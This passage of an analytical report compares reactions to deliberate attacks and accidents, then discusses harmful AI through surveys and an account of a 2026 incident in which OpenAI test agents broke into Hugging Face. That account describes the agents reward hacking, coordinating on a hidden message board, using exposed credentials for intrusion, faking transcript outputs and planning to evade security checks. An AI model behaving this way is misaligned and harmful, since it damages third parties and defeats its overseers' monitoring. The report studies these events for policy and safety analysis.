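Diverting an attacker to another target can still save lives if his second choice is less deadly. Suppose someone who would have brought down an airliner with 250 people on board shoots at a crowd instead and kills ten. Airport security has then saved 240 lives, even though an attack still took place. The objection also applies more to barriers than to punishment, because the attacker faces prison whichever target he chooses. But the threat of prison can't deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

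Penalties can deter carelessness too. The philosopher Wolff's *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* describes firms that spend more on safety than the rules require because an accident would damage their reputation. Fining a company that skipped its inspections might prevent more deaths than adding a year to a saboteur's sentence. Deterrence is therefore a reason to respond strongly to harms that people could have chosen to avoid, including harms from negligence. It is a reason to respond more strongly to malice only where malicious people are easier to deter than careless ones.

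### One attack signals more to come

An attack shows that somebody has the will and the means to do harm. Unless he is dead or in prison, he probably still has both. Hypotheses about his character matter because, as *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* (2025) points out, an attacker's intentions are some evidence of how he is likely to act in future.

How much more danger an attack signals depends on what people believed before it. Suppose the police in a city think there is a 10 per cent chance that an organised group is planning attacks there. If the group exists, the chance of an attack in any month is 20 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is 1 per cent. After one attack, the probability that the group exists is

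(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01) = about 69 per cent

After a first attack, the chance of another in the following month rises from about 3 per cent to about 14 per cent. It is then reasonable to be much more cautious, even if the first attack killed nobody.

A highly publicised incident can make people exaggerate the chance of similar harms if they take it as "a harbinger of doom", according to *Overblown*, The New Republic's review of a book by Mueller. Mueller and Stewart think people made this mistake after the September 11 attacks, which they call an aberration. They write that hardly any other terrorist act, before or since, has done even a tenth as much damage.

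But nobody could have known that in the autumn of 2001. The extra caution should have faded as evidence came in. In the example, twelve months without another attack would lower the probability that the group exists to about 15 per cent, if security hadn't changed. If the police had tightened security, a quiet year would be weaker evidence that the group didn't exist, because an active group might have found it harder to attack.

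The same arithmetic applies to accidents, such as derailments caused by a bad batch of steel rails. At Hatfield in England in 2000, a rail shattered under a high-speed train and four people died. Other track might have had the same fault, so it was sensible to look for it, and the railway imposed speed limits across the network while engineers checked. But the limits disrupted travel, and Wolff reports an estimate, without a clear source, that so many passengers switched to cars that perhaps five more people died on the roads in the first month.

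Wolff compares a derailment caused by poor track maintenance with one in which a car bursts a tyre, skids through a fence and ends up in front of a train. He uses the two cases to show that blame depends on the cause of a hazard. They also show that what we can infer about the future depends on the cause. We can infer almost nothing about the rest of the railway from the car accident, but poor maintenance may well have affected other track.

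The Flight 587 accident could also have happened again without an investigation, because other pilots had received the same rudder training and other aircraft had the same rudder system. Accidents can also spread. Brown and Cox cite the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which began by accident, as an example of the damage that an attack on a single electricity substation might do.

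Whether it is reasonable to treat an enemy's threat as worse depends on whether the cause of the harm is still there. A hostile group often remains after an attack, while a lone attacker who died in his own attack can do no more harm himself, though he may inspire others.

### Attacks harm more people than they injure

An attack that kills ten people may keep thousands of others at home. In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Waldron argues that security is more than a low chance of death or injury. People also need assurance that they will be safe, because they can't plan a career or bring up a family if their survival is a matter of luck. Someone who stays alive by hiding in a sealed room may be safe but isn't secure. If attacks destroy this assurance more than accidents do, they cause more damage than their death tolls show.

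Wolff suggests that an enemy's threat might be worse because malice may replace a known risk with an unknown one, which is harder to live with. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a machine will fail, but nobody can predict what a few arsonists will do next. He adds that sharks in shallow water create much the same uncertainty, although we don't usually hold them morally responsible. The damage therefore comes from uncertainty and not directly from malice.

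Ordinary accidents can also change how people live. Fewer child pedestrians die on the roads than in earlier decades. Wolff describes an argument by John Adams, a writer on risk, that this is because parents consider the roads so dangerous that they keep their children away. If Adams is right, children have lost a good deal of freedom because of traffic, and the falling death toll hides this.

Attacks may also weaken rules and trust that protect everyone. The philosopher Matthew Noah Smith argues that terrorism is especially objectionable because it threatens shared rules of war and the trust between nations that depends on them. *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* objects that other acts, such as belligerent speeches by national leaders, can do this too, and that a mere tendency to have bad effects can't make terrorism morally special. That is a fair objection to a claim about what terrorism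 essentially is, but an official estimating damage only needs to know what attacks tend to do. If they usually weaken trust more than accidents do, their expected damage is greater, even if not every attack has this effect.

A more serious difficulty is that people's fear may be out of proportion to the danger. Waldron imagines that many Americans in 2006 were as afraid of terrorism as would have been reasonable in Israel, where attacks were more frequent. Should their government have taken the precautions Israel took, just to calm them? What if only locking up all the young Muslim men in their cities would calm them? That would relieve some people's fears by destroying other people's security. Waldron doesn't solve this problem, but he won't avoid it by defining security as physical safety alone.

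Wolff doubts that governments could correct false fears with better information and spend safety money only on real dangers, because public education is expensive and rarely has much effect. He raises the unwelcome possibility that the cheapest way to reduce anxiety is to buy safety devices that are almost useless. He may be too pessimistic. Quick reassurance greatly reduced fear in Burns and Slovic's simulated city, so clear and early explanations may be cheaper than useless equipment.

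Fear is a real harm, so a government may spend money to reduce it. But it should compare the cost with that of other ways to reduce the same fear, and count the fear and disruption that its own precautions cause. This does not justify telling the public that an attack is more likely than it is, which would add to the harm.

### Does a wrong make a death worse?

Wolff compares three house fires, caused by rodents gnawing through a wire, an electrician's careless work, and arson. The people inside die equally horrible deaths in all three. A society might still decide to prevent arson first, on the grounds that arson adds a wrong to each death and that we have reason to prevent wrongs as well as deaths.

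Philosophers who have written about terrorism offer less support for this than one might expect. Samuel Scheffler argued in 2006 that terrorism is morally distinctive because the attacker kills some people to terrify others, and uses that terror to undermine the social order. But according to *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness*, which examines his view in detail, Scheffler meant only that terrorism has "a different moral anatomy" from other violence against civilians, not that it is worse.

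Kamm (2006), in *Terrorism and Several Moral Distinctions*, concludes that the features that make terrorism most seriously wrong are also found in some other acts. To separate these features, she imagines that the World Trade Center had housed military operations on September 11, and that the hijackers had attacked only to stop them. The hijackers would then have foreseen the civilian deaths and the terror without intending either, but the victims would still have died. McPherson, in *Is Terrorism Distinctively Wrong?*, similarly challenges anyone who thinks terrorism is distinctively wrong to explain what to say about the civilians who die in conventional wars.

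These comparisons are mostly between terrorism and other violence, and foreseen civilian deaths in a war are not accidents, so they don't show that murder is no worse than accidental death. They suggest that much of what seems special about terrorism comes from killing innocent people and frightening others, not from the aim alone.

Kamm also observes that a community couldn't discover years later that it had been the victim of standard terrorism, because nobody would have been terrified at the time. But it could discover a murder. Suppose a fatal fire that everyone thought was an accident turns out, 50 years later, to have been arson by someone who acted alone and died long ago. Nobody feared an attack, there was no further danger, and there is nobody left to punish. Many people would still feel that something worse had happened than they had thought. If they are right, the wrong itself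 makes the harm somewhat worse.

*Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* offers another explanation of that feeling. An intention may reveal something terrible about a person without making their act worse than a similar act with a different aim. On this view, people who learn of the arson have good reason to think worse of the arsonist, but an official has no extra reason to prevent such a death.

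The case for treating equal deaths equally is most persuasive from the point of view of the people at risk. Suppose a city of 100,000 people can afford either a wiring programme that would prevent ten deaths or an arson programme that would prevent eight. Before anyone knows who will die, the wiring programme lowers each resident's risk by 10 in 100,000 and the arson programme lowers it by 8. If the city chose the arson programme, everyone would have to accept a higher risk of dying so that fewer of the deaths would be murders.

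Someone who thinks wrongs matter can reply that they are bad for a community as well as the victim. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, shows that this is at least coherent. Philosophers often treat the rule against killing as a rule about not killing anyone oneself. Dougherty argues that it could instead give everyone, including bystanders, the same reason to oppose a killing. However, a rule about what people may do doesn't settle how to divide a fire safety budget, because an official who chooses the wiring programme doesn't kill anyone.

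To get from the rule to the budget, one has to say that a killing is a worse outcome than an accidental death, and how much worse. Dougherty mentions the well-known case of someone who could kill one innocent person and use her organs to save five others. If the only reason not to do so is that a killing is worse than a death, one killing must be worse than five deaths. An official who applied that figure consistently would prevent one murder rather than five fatal accidents. That is very hard to accept, and the ratio is well above 1.9, the highest for murder in the British survey. It is more likely that killing the innocent person is wrong for reasons unrelated to ranking outcomes.

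In the fire example, the two programmes would be equally good if a death by arson counted as 1.25 accidental deaths. It is hard to prove or rule out that much extra weight. It would apply to every murder, including killings within a family, not only to attacks by an enemy.

### Counting each reason once

Someone who accepts several of these arguments can easily count the same consideration twice, and deterrence is the clearest case. Suppose a police programme would stop plots that would otherwise kill 20 people a year and deter others that would kill ten. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the programme is worth $300 million a year, which already includes the value of deterrence.

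Now suppose an official reports that the plots the police would stop would kill 30 people, when the real figure is 20, because she reasons that attacks also encourage imitators. She then adds the ten lives saved by deterrence, which counts the effect on imitators twice. Her total is 40 lives, or $400 million, so a programme that costs $350 million seems worth funding. The correct total is the 20 lives saved directly plus the ten saved by deterrence, worth $300 million, which is less than the programme costs.

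Probability estimates can also count the same evidence twice. This happens if intelligence analysts raise their forecast because a group is still active and has switched targets before, and a minister then raises it again because "terrorists adapt".

An official can check for this by asking how much she would pay to prevent a death like the one in the hidden arson, where no fear spreads, no attacker remains and punishment deters no one. If she would pay twice as much as she would to prevent an accidental death, she values the wrong itself as highly as the loss of life. If she would pay the same, any extra weight she gives to attacks must come from probability, damage or deterrence, and she should be able to say how much comes from each.

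## Whether people see a harmful AI as a tool, an accident or an enemy

Before giving an attack extra weight, an official has to decide whether it was an attack. With human culprits, that depends on whether anyone wanted the damage, which may be hard to find out. When an AI system escapes control, the people responsible for it didn't want the damage, so it looks like an accident. But unlike a corroded valve, the system may also pursue a goal, hide what it is doing and look for a way round each new barrier.

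The four questions that separate an airliner bombing from a pilot's error don't settle whether people will see a harmful AI as a tool, an accident or an enemy. Whether anyone intended the harm depends on whether a program can have intentions. The immediate cause is neither a person nor nature. The system belongs to one's own side but doesn't do what that side wants. Only the fourth question, whether the cause can adapt, is fairly easy to answer, since an AI system often can.

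Experts also disagree about whether AI is a tool. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters, one of people who see AI as a "controllable tool" and one of people who see it as an "uncontrollable agent". Of those surveyed, 37 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 51 per cent expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so these percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. The clustering is more informative, because it shows that people who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that we can always turn it off.

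### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out a task with little human direction. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, or "flag". The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

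The main events were:

1. **8 July.** An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents by creating folders on a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them eventually used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. **8–9 July.** The agents worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag. They started looking for ways to fool it.
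3. **10–11 July.** One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. It later uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server reveal other files. Another agent then managed to run its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.
4. **12–13 July.** Many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.
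5. **19 July.** Agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it traced the break-in to its own tests the next day.

The agents gained nothing in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its version of the scoring program never checked how an agent had got the flag, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags on the first day. The known damage to customers was also limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but hadn't affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

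### What the agents were trying to do

Investigators of a human crime have to infer the motive from what suspects say and do. METR could also read the agents' "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it works through a problem. It used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Most agents had several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
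|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned them work | 25 |
| To reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly interested in the scoring program, and about 30 per cent in solutions or earlier attempts. None of these interests is a wish to hurt Hugging Face. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and a chain of thought may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour. But the pattern is plausible, because it fits what the agents spent the previous two days doing.

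The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that did.

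The agents also tampered with their records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent made a command appear to return a false result. All the examples METR noticed were small tests, and when the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they consistently aimed to fool the scoring program. They frequently planned ways round automated security checks but only rarely tried to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, gives a typical example of the worst attempts to deceive people, in which an agent proposed a malicious change to software under a misleading description.

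### Three readings of the same break-in

People could see these events as an engineering failure, as negligence by the developer or as an attack by a hostile agent. Studies of how people judge one another suggest that each reading should provoke a different reaction:

| Reading | Whom people judge | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering failure | Nobody, or the design | Little blame and no magnified damage, but possibly dread |
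| Developer negligence | OpenAI | Blame that grows with the damage, and a sense of betrayal among people who relied on the company |
| Hostile agent | The AI system | Magnified damage, a wish to punish and fear of further attacks |

OpenAI's account mostly describes an engineering failure. OpenAI attributes the incident partly to "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score. In a well-known example, a program learned to drive a boat in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar but more complex cheating. The test then gave agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

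If people accept this explanation, they should react much as New Yorkers did when they heard that Flight 587 had probably crashed by accident. They have nobody to hate, and engineers can look for the fault. But people can still dread a failure that seems new and uncontrollable, and software that teaches itself to break into other companies may seem both.

People who blame the developer can point to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in. California has since sued the company. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which suggests negligence. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a stronger allegation, that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology without adequate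 safeguards, which would be closer to recklessness. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This defence may make OpenAI look less careless than its competitors, but a problem shared by every major lab is hardly less worrying.

How people judge OpenAI could depend heavily on whether they think it was negligent or reckless. People often call a harm intentional if someone foresaw it and didn't care, as with Knobe's chairman. OpenAI says that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what this meant. Someone who believes that account should see negligence. Someone who thinks the leaders understood the danger and went ahead may call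 the break-in intentional, even though OpenAI didn't want it.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the events, comes closer to describing a hostile agent. It says of the 700 attackers, "If they were human, it'd have been multiple felonies." This reading has some support, because the agents broke in to learn about the scoring program. The agent that recognised the attack was out of scope and carried on also resembles Knobe's chairman. But this analogy assumes that an AI system can want and foresee things in the relevant sense, which a chain of thought doesn't prove.

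People who see a harmful AI as an enemy will probably make the same errors they make about human enemies. They may overestimate what the agents took, as participants in the river experiment overestimated the farmers' losses. They may also think the agents are more united than the evidence supports, as Jervis thought governments do with their rivals. The agents coordinated, and some assigned work to dozens of others, but they also overwrote one another's files, ignored requests to pause and based plans on false theories about when their computers would restart.

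People can hold more than one of these views at once. When a dog bites a child, we can say that the dog meant to bite and that the owner should have kept it on a lead. Similarly, OpenAI may have been negligent because it released goal-seeking agents into a weakly guarded system. People may expect more care from the company if they think its agents are more capable and persistent, so fearing the AI doesn't necessarily make them blame its maker less.

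Whether people see the agents as a tool, an accident or an enemy affects what the incident suggests about future danger less than one might expect. Copies of one AI model share the same tendencies, much as rails from a bad batch share the same defect. Unless OpenAI changes the model or its surroundings, similar tests could produce another attack. OpenAI had already wiped one message board when it rebuilt the server in early July, and agents in the next round of tests created another within days. Defenders should therefore plan for agents to adapt, whether or not the system is malicious.

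### Do people judge machines as they judge people?

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which Americans read stories about an action performed by either a person or a machine. People judged machines more by the outcome and humans more by their intentions. This would make the difference between how people judge deliberate and accidental harm smaller when a machine causes it.

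Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give an employee 8 out of 10 for blame if he leaked a database on purpose and 3 if he leaked it by mistake. If they judged a machine by the outcome alone, they would give it the same score in both cases, perhaps 5. People might then judge a serious malfunction harshly even if nothing about it looked deliberate. They might also judge the agents at Hugging Face mildly because the damage was limited, despite what the agents wrote in their chains of thought.

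*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) compared reactions to companies whose hiring decisions disadvantaged women. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. Both results fit the idea that people want to blame someone only when they see a bad motive. The second result counts against the negligence reading, because using a machine seems to reduce blame for the company as well as the machine. On this evidence, people would have been angrier at OpenAI if 700 of its employees had broken into Hugging Face.

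A hiring algorithm, though, follows a pattern in its data without appearing to want anything, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face hack wrote about their plans, celebrated each breakthrough and discussed whether to stop. If people's outrage is weak because they believe machines have no motives, it may be stronger toward systems that seem to have them.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human partner or a machine that performed equally well. People saw the machines as less capable of intentional action, by 0.71 of a standard deviation, and less responsible for outcomes, by 0.51. But when they had to rely on their partner, they trusted machines about as much as humans. The difference in trusting behaviour was 0.02 and not statistically significant.

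The result for responsibility comes mainly from studies of imagined encounters. The gap was 0.63 in the nine studies where people read about a hypothetical interaction, but 0.19, and not clearly different from zero, in the three where they dealt with a partner in real time. Three studies are too few to show that the gap disappears, but they are a reason for caution in using readers' judgments of a story to predict how victims of a real AI system would react.

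The machines have also changed. The experiments that Zhou and colleagues combined appeared between 2003 and 2024, and their "machines" ranged from simple rule-based programs to robots that a hidden person controlled. We therefore can't infer from them whether people in 2026 still see so little intention in an AI agent. The findings on outcomes and discrimination also predate the Hugging Face incident, so they are best read as evidence of what people thought of earlier systems.

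### Does human-like language make an AI seem more dangerous?

News reports say that AI agents "attacked" Hugging Face. A sceptic might suspect that such words make people see an enemy where there is only faulty software. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this worry between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed survey answers from 815 Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI.

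Most participants read neutral explanations of either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Half of these texts described the systems in human-like terms. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The survey asked whether the user, the developer or the AI was most responsible for various harms, and whether humans might lose control of AI. It also covered jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

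When Hou and colleagues pooled the data on the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control and all three kinds of responsibility. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI would match human teachers. Their method can distinguish support for "no effect" from data that are too weak to tell, so these 12 results are better evidence than a mere failure to find an effect.

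For language models alone, however, the results were inconclusive on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility, the two measures that matter most for a case like Hugging Face. The pooled result depends partly on recommendation systems, which few people are likely to see as potential enemies no matter how anyone describes them.

A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they were less confident in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is strong. The second is less certain because the questions about safety testing were different before and after the reading and always came in the same order, so the later questions may have drawn more sceptical answers. The data favoured no change in how responsible people thought developers and users were, and were inconclusive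 on loss of control.

The experiment suggests that a few human-like verbs in a neutral text have little immediate effect, but it didn't describe a harm and vary who or what seemed to have caused it. Researchers could do this by giving everyone the same facts about the Hugging Face break-in, including the five datasets, while varying whether the stated cause was a fault in training, a careless company or agents that knowingly broke the rules. They could then ask how much damage the break-in did. If the hostile version produced higher estimates, people would be magnifying harm by a machine as they do harm by a person.

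### Betrayal by a program

A small experiment in *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people condemned some machines more than others. Its 30 participants, aged 18 to 29, played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other. Each player got three points if both cooperated and one point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got five points and the cooperator got none. The points determined how much cash the participants received.

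Each participant believed they were playing 50 rounds against a human, 50 against a rule-based program and 50 against a language-model agent, but the same language model, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the moves in all 150. Afterwards, 25 of the 30 participants said they would condemn the language-model agent more than the rule-based program for a betrayal. One said the rule-based program was just following "fixed choices of code". Another was "very angry" with the language-model agent for defecting in the last round.

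A 25-to-5 split would hardly ever arise by chance, even with so few people. But the question offered only two answers, the language-model agent or the rule-based program, so participants who condemned both about equally still had to choose. It also left out the supposed human, so the result can't show whether people resent betrayal by an AI as much as betrayal by a person.

The researchers suggest that language models seem to act deliberately because they speak so naturally. But the opponents in this game never spoke and only chose whether to cooperate or defect, so participants must have brought this impression with them. The instructions may have encouraged it by describing the rule-based program as the work of expert programmers and saying that nobody had manipulated the language model. Participants could therefore blame the programmers when the rule-based program betrayed them, but only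 the model itself when the language model did.

Participants' behaviour was less clear than their answers. On average they cooperated in 47.7 per cent of rounds with the language-model agent and 47.5 per cent with the rule-based program, compared with 54.0 per cent with the supposed human. Men cooperated more with the language-model agent than with the rule-based program, while women did the opposite. The near-equal averages may hide a real difference between the sexes, or the difference may be noise, since there were only 15 people of each sex. The study used GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2024, and needs repeating with current agents and many more people.

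The break-in at Hugging Face isn't a good test of betrayal either. The company hadn't put the agents in charge of anything, so they were simply intruders. OpenAI was closer to being betrayed when its agents took over some of its own computers, but it was testing them because it didn't know what they might do.

Harm from an AI product that people rely on every day could instead feel like betrayal. People seem averse to betrayal even by airbags, which have no intentions. An AI assistant that reads someone's email, manages their money and remembers their worries has a protective role like an airbag's, and it may also seem to have a mind. In practice, people trust machines about as much as they trust other people, so they may trust an assistant enough to feel betrayed by it.

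Suppose three bank customers each lose $2,000 and never recover it. The first loses the money when the bank's computer misplaces a payment, and the second when a stranger hacks the account. The third loses it when the bank's AI assistant, which has handled her bills for a year, secretly moves the money to complete some other task. If betrayal aversion extends to AI, the third customer should be angrier than the first and demand more compensation, even though no person wanted her to lose the money. She might even be angrier than the second.

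The findings on algorithms and outrage suggest the opposite, because people may excuse the assistant as a mere machine and excuse the bank along with it. Which tendency is stronger probably depends on whether customers see the assistant as a faulty tool or as something that knew what it was doing to them.

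## How officials and the public weigh rivals' misuse of AI against loss of control

Officials have to divide money and attention among the dangers of AI before they know which will do the most harm. If they react to AI as people react to other threats, they will tend to put a rival's misuse ahead of loss of control, even if the two are equally likely and equally damaging. In surveys, practitioners and experts do rank misuse first, but there are several possible reasons for this, and the ranking changes with the question asked.

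### What 111 national security practitioners fear

The most direct evidence on officials comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people answered more than 70 questions. Of these respondents, 87 per cent work or have worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. This group includes former under secretaries, retired generals and intelligence leaders.

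In one question, they ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. The last figure in the table comes from *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release on the survey.

| Threat | Share who ranked it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72 per cent |
| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51 per cent |
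| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39 per cent |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39 per cent |
| AI's ability to infer sensitive information | 6 per cent |

The harm that an enemy wants comes first by a wide margin, which looks like the intent gap, but the question's wording may have widened that margin. Asking about threats to national security brings enemies to mind. The first option also covers two kinds of weapon and gives vivid examples, while the fourth describes people slowly handing over decisions. Someone who fears an AI system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory might not have recognised that fear in "gradually ceding agency". All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

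The percentages also don't measure how much worse people think one threat is than another. Someone who ranked misuse first and ceding agency second counts towards both figures. Since 72 and 39 add up to 111, at least 11 per cent of respondents must have put both in their top three.

The respondents also don't represent all American officials. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worry about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Any influence the funder had on the answers would more likely have raised concern about loss of control than about misuse, so the funding is a poor explanation for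 why misuse came first.

### A one-in-three chance of losing control

Respondents put misuse first even though 87 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 per cent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 per cent.

The 33 per cent is the median estimate of the chance of losing control, not the share of respondents who expect it, as the press release suggests. Mauro quotes the survey's lead author as saying at the launch that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but half of them put the chance at one in three or less.

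It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. According to the press release, the question was about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is close to the strictest definitions of loss of control. But several respondents described something slower and less dramatic in their written comments. One worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about the decline of human skills. A government could end up in that position even if no AI system had escaped or disobeyed an order.

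The answers about catastrophe suggest that most respondents expected loss of control to be survivable. They estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2050 that kills more than 10 million people. About 40 per cent put it at 5 per cent or higher, and the typical estimate was below that. Suppose someone gives loss of control a 33 per cent chance and catastrophe a 5 per cent chance. Even if every catastrophe resulted from loss of control, the chance that losing control would kill 10 million people could be no more than about

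5 / 33 = 15 per cent

This calculation is rough because it combines typical answers to two questions that cover different periods, and few respondents can have done it themselves. But it offers a reason for ranking misuse first that doesn't depend on malice. Someone could think that loss of control is quite likely but can usually be contained, and still worry more about an engineered pandemic because it would kill far more people, even though it is less likely.

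The survey can't show whether respondents did think this. They estimated how likely loss of control was and ranked both dangers, but nobody estimated the probability that an adversary will use AI to kill a certain number of people within ten years. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether respondents gave misuse more weight than its probability and damage deserved.

### Who thinks the risk is already too high?

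According to the press release, 61 per cent of respondents felt that the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for pursuing American leadership in AI. This is true only of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these,

- 25 put the probability in a higher range than their limit
- 9 put it in the same range
- 22 put it in a lower range

The 61 per cent is therefore 34 people, or about 31 per cent of the whole sample. For the nine in the middle, the answers don't show whether the estimated risk or the acceptable risk was higher. Someone who chose "1 to 5 per cent" for both might think the risk is 2 per cent and 4 per cent is acceptable. Many of the others declined to set a limit. Of those who answered that question, 24 per cent said they were too uncertain to name one, 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent and 12 per cent set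 it at 20 per cent or higher.

The comparison isn't specifically about loss of control either, although the lead author described it that way at the launch. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the question was about an "AI-caused" catastrophe. That could include one caused by a terrorist who used AI to design a virus, even if the AI did exactly as he asked. Some of the 34 may have been thinking mainly of misuse.

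### Where the same people fear accidents more

The survey also covered particular uses of AI, and the most common fear changed with the subject:

| Subject | Most common concern | Share who ranked it in their top three | Does it require an enemy who means harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and US national security | Adversarial misuse | 72 per cent | Yes |
| Military use of AI | AI speeds up decisions beyond human command | 62 per cent | No |
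| AI in nuclear weapons systems | Erroneous or ambiguous AI advice | 62 per cent | No |
| AI in nuclear weapons systems | People trust AI too much when short of time | 62 per cent | No |
| AI-driven cyber threats | Attacks come faster than defenders can respond | 70 per cent | Yes |

The nuclear section is the most informative. The 42 people who chose to answer it were mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear, biological and similar weapons. In their written answers, their main fear was that an AI error, a misreading or faked data would lead to unplanned nuclear use. One described a false warning that speeds up decisions during a crisis and contributes to "inadvertent nuclear escalation". Others worried that a weaker state might build a system to launch its missiles automatically after an attack, and that the system might malfunction.

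These people spend their careers thinking about enemies, and the damage from a nuclear war would be enormous however it started. If malice alone decided what they feared most, they should have named a deliberate strike or sabotage. They may have reasonably judged that a mistake was more likely, because deterrence works fairly well against a deliberate strike but can't stop a mistake.

The subject of each question also influenced the answers. A question about risks to nuclear weapons systems makes people think of failures in their own equipment, while a question about cyber threats makes them think of an attacker. The table shows that the 72 per cent for adversarial misuse isn't a fixed preference that practitioners apply to every question about AI, but it doesn't show that they fear accidents more in general.

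Respondents also supported limits on their own side's AI. When asked which uses of AI should be off-limits, 96 per cent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 32 per cent favoured safety, 29 per cent favoured speed and 38 per cent wanted a balance. Only 2 per cent strongly preferred speed. Although respondents ranked a rival's misuse first, most evidently did not conclude that the United States should race.

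### What 272 experts estimated

A panel run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) provides the estimates that the practitioner survey lacks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to judge 24 risks. The study ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks at banks and other large companies.

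For each risk they knew well, experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. They did this for a world with no new precautions against AI risks and for one with practical, cost-effective precautions. These four risks are the most useful for comparing misuse with loss of control:

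| Risk | Does anyone have to mean the harm? | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
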